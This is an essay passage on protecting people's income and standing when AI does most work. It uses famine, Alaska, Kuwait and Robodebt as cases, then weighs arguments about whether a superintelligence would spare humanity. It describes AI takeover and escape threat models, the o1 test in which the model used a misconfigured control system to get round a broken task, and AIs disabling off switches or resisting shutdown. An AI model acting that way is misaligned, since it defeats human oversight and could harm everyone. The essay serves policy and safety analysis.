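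Ó Gráda nevertheless agrees with Sen that the shortfall alone would not have caused such a famine, and he blames wartime priorities. Neighboring provinces blocked grain exports. Under a plan made in Delhi, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. The British war cabinet knew that Bengal was short of food and declined in September to divert ships to carry more. Its members answered to voters in Britain, and the starving could not remove them.

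The Bengal famine is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that people can go hungry amid plenty, but it is good evidence that it matters who controls the food. Food was scarce enough that its distribution mattered, and people who did not depend on the villagers decided where it went.

### From famine to a rich economy

Sen attributed the absence of famine in rich countries to social security rather than to wealth. Unemployment in Britain and America was so high when he was writing that he expected many people would starve without it. High average income made the benefits affordable, but the unemployed could buy food because they had a legal right to those benefits.

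If AI took over most work, that claim would matter to nearly everyone, and it would have to keep up with prices. Sen notes that people can lose access to food when another group grows richer and buys more of it, even if the total supply is unchanged. AI companies could do the same to households living on a fixed payment by outbidding them for land and energy. The economy could easily afford to raise the payment, but the households would depend on somebody else to do it.

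*Universal basic services*, one of the proposals that Trammell and Ho describe, would avoid part of this problem by having free public services provide necessities such as food and housing directly. Recipients would be in roughly the sharecropper's position, protected from prices but dependent on whoever runs the service.

The comparison with Bengal is limited because the province had almost no margin to absorb a bad year. An economy that needed only a five-hundredth of its output to support everyone could still do so after enormous losses, or through the charity of a few owners, so mass starvation is much less likely than in 1943. Sen's approach also covers only what people can obtain within the law, so it is little help in analyzing a party strong enough to ignore the law. Its main lesson for a rich economy is that people need a claim they can enforce. Recent history has several examples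 of payments that were easy to withdraw even though the funds behind them were ample.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives and invests at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals. A formula in state law sets aside half of 21% of the fund's net income over five years for residents. In 2016 this came to an estimated $1.362 billion, which implies net income of about $13 billion over the five years.

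The legislature approved the full amount. But oil prices had collapsed and the state was running a large deficit, so Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Each eligible resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected. The fund was worth more than $50 billion at the time.

One serving and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment to the state constitution that created the fund also allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends without voting on it every year. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The constitution generally forbids lawmakers to reserve state revenue for a particular purpose, and the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out of it. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other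 state programs." The court ruled unanimously, the Anchorage Daily News reported in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017). Bill Wielechowski, the senator who brought the case, told the Associated Press (2017) that the ruling showed the need to put the dividend in the constitution.

The wealth that Alaskans own collectively is much better protected than the payment each of them receives. Spending the fund's principal requires a constitutional amendment, but a governor can halve the dividend with a veto that only three-quarters of the legislature can override.

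But this was not subordination, because the money Walker withheld stayed in a public account and Alaskans could vote for somebody else. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. Legislators have still usually paid less than the formula would give, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000. Some voters presumably prefer schools, or having no state income tax, to a larger check. Alaskans also do not live on the dividend. If they did, a politician who halved it would face far more opposition, but Alaskans would also lose much more if that opposition failed.

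### Kuwait's citizens

A government can also stop paying people by changing who qualifies. Kuwait has about 7% of the world's proven oil reserves and pays for an unusually generous welfare state. The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025) lists benefits of citizenship that include health care, education, public-sector jobs, subsidized housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations. Only about a third of Kuwait's residents are citizens.

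In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Meshal al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. The government then began revoking citizenships on a scale unprecedented in Kuwait. By October 2026 more than 50,000 people had lost theirs, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). That is about one for every thirty citizens. The count is uncertain. Global Voices' *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf* (2026) put it at more than 42,000 in July. Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile* reports that the government stopped announcing regular figures in September 2025, and that campaigners think the total could be as high as 200,000. The revocations have continued. Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026) reported that many in a single set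 of decrees in June, and the same paper's *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026), published on 6 December, reported another 33.

Nearly 29,000 of the people affected by August 2025, more than half the total, were women who had become citizens by marrying Kuwaiti men, in some cases decades earlier. Many had given up another nationality because Kuwait does not allow two. The government describes the campaign as a response to forged documents and fraud. Under a later decree, a woman who became Kuwaiti through marriage loses her citizenship when her husband dies or the marriage ends, unless she has children, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*.

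It is less clear how many people have lost their benefits. Kuwait's social affairs ministry promised in August 2025 that the women would keep all their benefits if they "regularised their status". Some could not meet that condition. Officials told one woman, a former Saudi citizen, to recover her Saudi nationality if she wanted to be treated like a Kuwaiti, but Saudi Arabia refused to help. The New Arab's *Stateless overnight* describes a woman who discovered she was no longer Kuwaiti when a gym declined her credit card, because the authorities had frozen her bank account. Another, a retired civil servant, went more than six months without her pension. Even women who kept their benefits lost their political rights.

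Dependence on the state also made complaining risky. Middle East Eye reported the case of Iman, a woman born in Kuwait who said in an online discussion that she would recover her citizenship "through the law". The authorities accused her of insulting the state, cut off her phone line and her access to public health care, and eventually deported her to Egypt without her children.

Kuwait had not run out of money when it took away these people's citizenship. Andrew McIntosh of the rights group Salam thinks the aim is partly to preserve welfare for fewer citizens as the country prepares for a future with less oil. If he is right, the people who keep their citizenship gain from the removal of others. So even when a majority lives on state payments, it may protect the payments and still agree that some people should not get them. The campaign was popular at first, when Kuwaitis believed its targets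 were fraudsters.

The loss of parliament seems to have mattered a great deal. Kuwait's elected members had often obstructed the cabinet, and the mass revocations began only after they were gone. People who lose their citizenship cannot have the decision reviewed by a court. So Kuwait shows what can happen to recipients once independent institutions stop working, but it is much weaker evidence that a functioning democracy would do the same. Wealth was not much protection either. Mahmoud Haidar, a billionaire, was reportedly among the 415 people who lost their nationality in October.

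### What automation adds

A government can cut people off without AI, as Kuwait's officials did with decrees and lists of names. But AI would make it much cheaper to decide about each person separately. Suppose an official takes two hours to review one person's payments, at a cost of $100. Reviewing a million people then costs $100 million, which makes financial sense only if the likely saving is larger. If software does each review for a cent, reviewing a million people costs $10,000. The payer can then afford to review everyone every day and adjust each person's payment according to where they live, what they buy or what they write online.

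Automated benefit offices, like automated armies, would have no staff who might refuse an order or tell a journalist. Human staff are a limited safeguard, however. Officials and courts helped outsiders plunder the Osage, and Kuwait's civil service has carried out its orders.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when decisions take little work to make, even with very simple software. Australians on benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and their payment depends on what they earned in that time. The scheme compared these reports with annual tax records by dividing a person's yearly income by 26 and treating the result as what the person had earned in every two-week period.

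Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other half while truthfully reporting no income. His tax record shows A$26,000. The formula spreads this over the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits. The government would demand repayment unless he could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. The automated system could send 20,000 notices a week, about as many discrepancies as officials had previously checked in a year.

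In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

The legal flaw was simple, but stopping the scheme took years. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the ruling bound nobody else and the government kept sending notices. Deanna Amato, a government worker with a debt of a few thousand dollars, later took her case to the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019, the court declared her debt unlawful, and officials stopped relying on averages alone. The government later promised refunds and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another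 A$475 million.

In 2023, more than three years after the scheme ended, a royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had warned senior officials in 2017 that the system was raising false debts. Under the old process, an officer with her doubts could have declined to pursue a case, but the automated system sent notices without involving officers like her.

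People designed Robodebt and chose to continue it, so the software was not solely to blame. Automation also made the debts easier to challenge in one respect. The same formula had produced hundreds of thousands of them, so one court case was enough to discredit nearly all of them. If a thousand officials had each made different mistakes, lawyers would have had to challenge the cases one by one. A uniform error does more harm than an individual one, but it is easier to prove, at least when the formula is simple enough for a judge to follow.

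That condition is harder to meet with newer systems. In the United States, patients' families have sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They allege that staff had to keep close to its estimates, that only about 0.2% of patients refused care appealed, and that over 90% of the refusals they appealed were overturned. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of the case to proceed. If the families' numbers are right, almost all patients refused care would go without it or pay for it themselves. Some of the refusals nobody appealed would be correct, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but nobody would find out how many.

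In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary. The companies receive a share of the money that refusals save. A licensed clinician has to approve each refusal, but a clinician who reviews hundreds of recommendations a day may have little time to disagree.

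### Administering the rules and setting them

In all these cases people wrote the rules, or at least the contracts and laws that the software was supposed to follow. This is why the Federal Court could rule against Robodebt. Its formula calculated benefits differently from the method required by statute, and a judge could compare the two.

The situation would be very different if an AI system also decided what people should receive. Suppose a government tells a system to divide a national income fairly, and the system gives one woman 30% less than her neighbor. She could ask a court to check for a mistake, but the court would have no rule to compare the payment with and could only judge whether the outcome seemed fair. The government could still replace the system if officials understood enough to tell whether a new one would be better.

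A system might also come to set the rules without anyone deciding that it should. An estimate such as nH Predict's starts as advice, but if managers penalize staff who depart from it, it becomes the rule in practice, even though the written policy has not changed.

Good administration does not protect people from a bad owner, because even a perfectly accurate system would apply a rule that denied income to the owner's critics. If the AI itself set the rules, people would need the power to override or replace it, and a friendly owner who lacked that power could not give it to them.

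### Who could take the income away

Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control over capital they give people, which matters because people with more control are harder to cut off. The table adds to their ranking a constitutional dividend like the one Wielechowski wants.

| Arrangement | What a person would have | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from owners | No enforceable claim | The owners, at any time |
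| Yearly transfer | A payment set in the budget | A government, in a single budget |
| Constitutional dividend | A payment that an ordinary budget cannot cut | Anyone able to amend or suspend the constitution |
| Public fund with voting shares | A vote for the government that runs the fund | Anyone who controls the government |
| Shares in each person's name | Dividends and perhaps votes in the company | Legislatures and courts, or the holder by selling |
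| Shares with an off switch | Dividends and the ability to stop some machines | Anyone able to disable the switch or build new machines without one |

Gifts could last if owners valued one another's cooperation and each cooperated only with owners who kept giving. Trammell and Ho mention this possibility mainly to show how fragile it is, since one shock or a new agreement among the owners could end the giving. They know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

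Yearly transfers can immediately reach people who own nothing. A government can raise them as the economy grows and change them if they turn out badly. Recipients who doubt that the payments will continue can use the money to buy shares or a family farm. Trammell and Ho also argue that transfers might survive even if the recipients had no leverage. A rich citizen who refuses to pay taxes today faces a legal system that all the other taxpayers fund, so no individual owner gains by refusing. This is a good reason to doubt that one greedy owner could end the system, but it does not apply if the owners agree to stop paying together.

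Transfers also need a source of revenue that AI companies cannot easily move abroad. Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, a percentage surcharge on the price of using AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and companies already charge by the token. The tax would apply only to final customers, so a company using AI to make something else would not pay it. Because the tax applies where people use the AI, a country could collect it from a company whose data centers are elsewhere. The firms that rent out computing power would check the number of tokens.

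This is a sensible way to pay for transfers, but it would do little to keep them going. Suppose a government pays its people 100 and gets 10 back when they spend some of it on AI. If it stops the payments, it saves 100 and loses only 10. Irwin and colleagues recommend passing such taxes before governments lose their reason to care about citizens, and that advice applies even more strongly to rules that would protect the payments.

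Guaranteeing the dividend in Alaska's constitution would have prevented Walker's veto. Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters, and its rule protecting the fund's principal has lasted since 1976. But a guarantee would also make it hard for the state to reduce the dividend in an emergency. The delegates who wrote the constitution considered reserved revenues "a fiscal evil" because they take control of spending away from elected officials. That seems a smaller problem in an economy with far more money than anyone needs. A constitutional guarantee would still depend on institutions to uphold it, and Kuwait's emir has suspended parts of that country's constitution.

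Unlike small shareholders, a public fund can invest in private companies that accept only large investors, and it can use its votes to influence how companies behave. Trammell and Ho note that an active, democratically run fund might therefore give people more influence over companies than if each of them held a few shares. The fund would also keep receiving dividends if a company moved abroad. But whether people benefit from the fund depends on who runs it. Kuwait has one of the oldest sovereign wealth funds in the world. Outside estimates put it at roughly $1 trillion, or more than $600,000 per citizen, but this wealth did not help the people the government decided were not citizens.

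Shares in each person's name are harder to revoke quietly. To take them, a government would have to change or ignore property law, which may make other shareholders worry about their own holdings. The dividends reach the owner directly, wherever the company operates. The usual objection is that poor people would sell their shares early or invest badly. Trammell and Ho accept this as a possible reason to restrict sales and add a second reason. Widespread ownership may protect everybody by making it harder for a few rich people to dominate politics, but a person who sells a share keeps the whole price and bears only a tiny part of the political harm, so too many people might sell. Restrictions can also be dangerous, as the Osage found, and even people who never sold could have their stake diluted.

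Voting rights matter too. If 300 million citizens own 90% of a company but their shares carry no votes, the owner of the other 10% runs it. Citizens would receive most of any dividends, but that owner would decide whether to pay them or reinvest the profits.

The last arrangement, which Trammell and Ho admit might sound "cartoonish", is meant to replace the strike. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a device that could direct it, shut it down or destroy it. If such devices covered 60% of a country's power plants and half of the owners shut theirs down, generation capacity would fall by 30%. A threat on that scale could restore the bargaining power that workers now have. Saboteurs and blackmailers could also exploit the devices, and Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks if governments implemented the arrangement badly.

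An off switch would also lose its value quickly in a growing economy. If the number of machines doubled every year and only today's machines had switches, half of all machines would have one after a year and an eighth after three years. People would need a law requiring a switch on every new machine and a way to check that the switches worked.

Several of these arrangements together would protect people from human owners better than any one alone, because a ruler would have to defeat the courts, the fund and millions of shareholders separately. That advantage shrinks if the same AI systems run the courts, keep the share registers and send out the payments. A switch is the only item in the table that could work without those systems' cooperation, but a capable system trying to stop the payments would have strong reason to disable the switches first.

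## Whether an AI with ample energy would have reason to leave people their share

An AI system that could disable its own off switches, run the courts and direct the police would not have to leave people anything. How much they kept would depend on what the system wanted and what it expected to happen if it took the rest. One hope is that the sun gives off so much energy that an AI would not bother to take the share that reaches Earth.

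### What a gap for Earth would cost

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that Earth's share of sunlight is tiny and works out how tiny. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep daylight on Earth, it would have to leave a gap. The gap's share of the Sun's output is the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun, divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun:

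πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

R is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million meters, and d is the distance to the Sun, about 150 billion meters. The AI would give up one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77.

Arnault would never miss $77, but he would send it to someone only if he wanted to. In the same way, an AI that did not care whether anyone lived on Earth would have no reason to accept even the very small loss from leaving the gap.

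Yudkowsky is arguing only against a claim he hears from people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They say the solar system is so large that superintelligent machines will have no use for Earth's resources, whatever the machines want. The calculation refutes this claim but leaves open whether AI systems might care about people a little. Yudkowsky doubts that too, for other reasons.

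He adds a figure that makes the energy needed to spare people look even smaller. At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies need about 800 gigawatts. That is less than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates and about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In the comparison with Arnault's fortune, it equals about a thirtieth of a cent. Growing food in fields takes hundreds of times as much energy, because crops store so little of the light that falls on them, but even that is under 1% of Earth's sunlight.

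Keeping people alive would take only a small part of the light falling on one planet. An optimist can take this as good news, since almost any motive for keeping them alive would be enough. But the size of the solar system then has very little to do with the outcome, because an AI with no such motive would have no reason to spare that energy even if it had a whole galaxy.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in question. Anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare something for others would have been right. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault pays for things he cares about. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion causes at $77 each, and there are far more possible causes than that.

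Another reader fairly objected to the comparison because people would be asking the AI to let them keep something, which is a smaller request than asking for a gift. Most people who would refuse to give a stranger $77 still wouldn't steal $77 from one. But they hold back because they think theft is wrong or fear being caught, and an AI might have neither reason.

### Why an AI might want all the energy

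The calculation alone does not show that any AI would close the gap. An AI content with a few gigawatts would have no use for a ring of collectors around the Sun. Yudkowsky therefore also needs the premise that at least some powerful AI would want all the energy it could get, and he gives several reasons for it.

One reason an AI might not settle for modest resources is commercial. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training a system to solve them also makes it persistent. Yudkowsky's example is a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave an early version of its o1 model in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured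 control system on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

He also argues that an easygoing AI might not stay that way. A lazy person who could create tireless servants might well do so, and a lazy AI could build a successor that was not lazy. And if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, at least one of them will probably be a goal that always benefits a little from more energy. If each goal has only a 2% chance of being like this, the chance that at least one of the hundred is like this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

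Game-playing programs offer some evidence against him. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player, noticed that DeepMind's AlphaGo often gave away points near the end of a game it was sure to win, and finished half a point ahead. Its training had rewarded winning, regardless of the margin. So a system can be extremely capable without taking everything it can. The o1 example is also weaker than it looks, because it shows persistence at an assigned task, which can have an end.

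But Yudkowsky's argument does not require every AI to be insatiable. If 999 systems out of a thousand were satisfied with a little, the last one could take what they left unless the others stopped it. Modest systems would therefore protect people only if they also policed the rest, though a world in which most systems did so might be fairly safe.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, gives a reason for an AI to attack people that has nothing to do with energy. He observes in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, replied that providing several superintelligent police for every human would take far less than a trillionth of the resources available. If Shulman is right, an AI would not need to kill people to be safe from them. But people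 with several incorruptible guards each would have no prospect of changing who ruled them.

### Whether very slight kindness would be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that an AI takeover would be terrible, but thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too sure it would kill everyone. He estimated in a reply to Soares that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. Most of the gain would come from building as fast as possible, which would ruin the climate and other conditions people need. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month.

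A separate figure suggests that this range is reasonable. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that the expansion of the universe makes about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies unreachable each year. An AI that wanted to settle the universe would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of them by waiting a month.

Christiano argues that an AI would gain so little by taking people's share that even a very weak preference about people would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's own income is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping animals and honoring gods that most of them do not believe in. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilization that built it. Training shapes a system's preferences in messy ways, so an AI could easily end up with some regard for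 people among many other goals.

This is close to Yudkowsky's own argument about the hundred goals. The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that one of them is insatiable and that another concerns people. An AI with both kinds of goal might take nearly all of the Sun's light and still set aside a trillionth for humanity.

A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380,000 gigawatts, enough to run every human body more than 400 times over, but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that now reaches Earth. An AI willing to give up only that much could keep everyone alive in a compact artificial habitat, but it would not leave Earth its sunlight, so people would lose their share even if they survived. As one reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked, air and food are free or cheap only while nobody is taking the planet apart.

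Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would have to care about people in just the right way, and that most ways of caring slightly would turn out badly. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. Another might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s. A third might count all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or an AI might edit people until it liked them better, much as a well-meaning conservationist with enough power might remove the parasites from a rainforest.

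The supplement presents these as illustrations, not forecasts. They show that "caring a little" covers many outcomes, some of them worse than death, but they do not establish that good outcomes are rare, because nobody knows how likely an AI would be to have each possible set of preferences. Modern systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, and companies train them to treat people well. Both should make recognizable kindness more likely than it would be if preferences were drawn at random. But training that produces kind behavior in ordinary conversations might produce something else in a system powerful enough to remake the world, and there is no safe way to test this.

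People sometimes hope that charity would be enough, since a rich enough economy needs only one generous member. Suppose output is ten thousand times today's roughly $100 trillion, and feeding 8 billion people costs $2 a day each, or about $6 trillion a year. A donor who received 0.01% of the economy's income, whether a human owner or an AI, could cover that with about 6% of their own income.

How much people gain from having many possible donors depends on whether the AI systems' characters are independent. If each of a hundred systems independently had a 5% chance of being generous, the chance that at least one was would be over 99%. But a hundred copies of one model would probably all be generous or all be indifferent, so the chance would be about 5%. A generous system would also have to obtain land and energy that other systems wanted for themselves, and no stronger system could object.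 Whatever people received would be charity, not an entitlement in Sen's sense.

Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover at around 50%, but he thinks indifference is one of the less likely causes. He worries most about a conflict between AI systems, in which moving a few days faster could win one side a much larger share of everything, even though the total would hardly change. Weaker systems might also kill many people while seizing power, either to carry out threats or because they could not be sure of controlling them any other way. Abundance would not prevent such a war, since each side would be fighting over its share of the total. A small amount of kindness would not protect people if sparing them could make a system lose.

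### An AI that might be in a test

Even an AI with no kindness might spare people if it suspected that somebody was watching. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes a way to encourage that suspicion. If humanity eventually builds a superintelligence that shares its values, humanity could use a little of its wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool a young AI that had just taken over its simulated world.

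The operators would then watch the AI. It would pass if it prevented other dangerous AI, left people unharmed, and rewrote its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do this early, before it became clever enough to tell whether its world was real. If it passed, the operators would give it ten planets in the real universe.

An AI that took over the actual Earth could not be sure that it was outside such a test. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one. Sparing people gains R planets in a test and costs C planets in reality, so it is worthwhile if

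p × R > (1 − p) × C

If the reward is ten planets and sparing Earth means giving up one, p has to exceed only 1/11, or about 9%. The AI may lose much more than one planet, because sparing Earth could delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of everything within reach, even if alien civilizations are expanding too, and thinks people would have enough to promise more than that.

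Matolcsi reports several objections from Soares. Humanity might almost never succeed with AI, which would leave few successful descendants to run the tests, and those descendants might find better uses for their planets. Matolcsi replies that they could run more simulations to make up for the low odds, and that a few determined people could pay for them, and he promises to be one of those people.

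A harder problem, which Matolcsi also lists, is that the AI might imagine many other kinds of simulator. If half rewarded mercy and half rewarded conquest, the incentives would cancel out. He thinks people's own descendants are the most obvious candidates, but this is a guess about how a mind that does not exist yet would reason. The AI might also dismiss the whole idea, as many shrewd politicians would. And in a close fight for control, it might give up a few hypothetical planets and use whatever weapons would win. Matolcsi doesn't present the plan as a reliable defense.

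If the plan worked, people could raise children, govern themselves and work on improving Earth, and the AI would step in only to stop them from destroying themselves. They would not have full standing, because the AI alone would judge which technologies were too dangerous, and nobody could appeal its decisions or replace it. But its promise would be written into its code, so it would be harder to withdraw than a kindness the AI could reconsider every year.

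### Trade between very unequal parties

People might also survive because they are useful, or at least because fighting them would not be worth the effort. Yudkowsky compares the hope of trading with a superintelligence to the hope of selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would refuse even if he would enjoy the cookie, because he can buy one elsewhere for much less. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work would be worth enough to keep them alive, just as it did not for horses when machines replaced them.

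Others say that humans would be to AI as ants are to humans, and humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks people don't hire ants because they can't explain the job to them, not because ants have nothing to offer. A colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day, and she estimates that it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also inspect pipes and chase away pests. AI systems can talk to people, so communication would not be an obstacle to trade between them.

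Grace concedes that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. But even if AI had no use for people's work, they could offer to get out of its way, which would save it the effort of removing them by force. Their agreement to move would probably be the last thing they had to sell, and each sale would leave them with less. The price would also fall as removing them became easier.

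In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter answers that violence can be a bad deal even when it is easy. The United States could occupy Costa Rica without much trouble, but the gain would not justify even that small effort. Similarly, an AI that attacked people might frighten other AI systems it hoped to trade with. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a superintelligence with advanced enough weapons could kill everyone and lose almost nothing. Since both the gain and the loss would be small, whether an attack would be worthwhile depends on which is smaller, and on whether other powerful systems would mind.

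### Contracts and rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to use law to change the incentives. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that current law puts people and advanced AI in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves the victim with 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. The AI does better by attacking whether it expects people to stay peaceful (5 instead of 3) or to attack (1 instead of 0). People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 instead of 3. Both sides have reason to fear an attack, since an AI with unwelcome goals can expect its makers to switch it off or retrain it, and people cannot make a legally binding promise not to.

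As a remedy, *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. People and AI systems could then make many small deals, and each side would have something to lose by cheating. For example, if each side earned 3 a round from peaceful trade, it would have 30 after ten rounds. A side that attacked in the first round would get 5, then perhaps 1 in each of the nine rounds of fighting that followed, for a total of 14. The paper argues that a bare right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection many countries give animals, would do little by comparison.

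This depends on the victim being able to fight back. If the first attack were decisive, and the attacker could then collect 4 a round undisturbed, it would earn 41 and have no reason to keep the peace. Trade rights are therefore most useful while AI systems are strong enough to want a deal but too weak to be certain of winning. Trade rights would also let AI systems build up property, which could make a decisive attack possible sooner.

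*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests a form of ownership that would keep people involved. An "algorithmic corporation" would have human owners but AI managers, and it could hold money and computing power in its own name. If the corporation broke the law, courts could take some of these assets. Since an AI needs computing power for whatever it wants to do, the managers would have a selfish reason to obey. But the threat depends on the court's ability to collect, and a system that controlled its own data centers and their guards could ignore it.

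If courts could enforce judgments against an AI, legal rights would protect people better than the AI's kindness or its fear of being tested. A person with an enforceable contract can insist on its terms, so the AI's motives matter much less. People would have standing as well as food. But some proposals would give up a large part of that standing to get the AI's agreement. *Against Coercion* (2026) blames the danger of a takeover mainly on people's ability to turn AI off, and would give each system inalienable ownership of its own software and the computing power it needs. This might well remove a motive for attack, but it would also remove people's main way to stop a system that had started to dominate them.

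Others think the two aims are compatible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that temporary shutdowns need not violate an AI's rights because an AI, unlike a human, can resume where it stopped. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people would keep their own right to government protection from harm by AI. A law could, for instance, let officials pause a system but not delete it. An AI that mainly wanted to continue existing might accept this, but one racing a rival might consider a long pause as bad as deletion.

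In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommended paying AI systems for their work, building institutions that could make contracts with them credible, and training them to be very averse to risk. Abundance could help if AIs are risk-averse. If an AI's satisfaction from x units of resources is x/(1 + x), each extra unit adds less than the one before. A guaranteed wage of 2 units is then worth about 0.67 to it, while an attempted takeover with an even chance of winning a million units or nothing is worth about 0.5. This AI would take the wage. An AI that valued every unit equally would rebel, because its expected gain from the takeover would be 500,000 units.

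A rich society could easily afford such wages, but the wage needed to prevent a rebellion would rise with the AI's chance of success. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, the wage would have to be 9 units to match the value of a takeover, and at 99% it would have to be 99. An AI that was certain to win would do better by rebelling unless its wage at least equaled everything it could seize. Paying it would therefore work best while people could still make a takeover likely to fail.

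## Rich powers that dispossessed weaker groups

Nobody can yet observe how an AI far stronger than people would treat them, but there are many historical cases of rich and powerful parties deciding whether to leave a weaker group its land. These cases suggest that having plenty does not reliably stop the strong from taking what others own. The United States expelled the Cherokee when its government had more money than it could use, one of Britain's richest families cleared thousands of tenants from its Scottish estate, and Britain and the United States removed the people of the Chagos Islands near the end of the long postwar boom. All three are examples of dispossession, which means taking a group's land, property or legal claims without its free consent.

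### The Cherokee and Georgia

In 1835 a federal census counted 16,542 Cherokee in Georgia and the neighboring parts of Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina. They had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language, and the richer families held slaves. Their claim to the land rested on treaties, including the 1791 Treaty of Holston, in which the United States agreed to "solemnly guarantee" all the land that the Cherokee had not given up.

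In 1802 Georgia gave up its claim to what became Alabama and Mississippi, and in return the federal government promised to buy the Indian land inside the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. That promise was hard to reconcile with its treaty with the Cherokee. The Cherokee eventually refused to sell any more. White Georgians wanted the land for cotton, and in the late 1820s prospectors found gold on it. Georgia then declared Cherokee laws void, barred Cherokee from testifying against white people in court, and forbade them to dig for gold on their own land.

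The federal government had plenty of money. It paid off the whole national debt in January 1835, and in 1837 it distributed about $28 million of its surplus to the states. The country also had plenty of land. Anyone could buy public land further west for $1.25 an acre, or $200 for a 160-acre farm, and the government sold about 20 million acres in 1836 alone. Georgia divided the Cherokee country into about 18,000 farm lots of 160 acres and 35,000 gold lots of 40 acres, a total of 4.3 million acres. Starting in 1832, it gave the lots away by lottery while the Cherokee were still living there. Some 85,000 people entered the draw for the farm lots, even though land was plentiful elsewhere.

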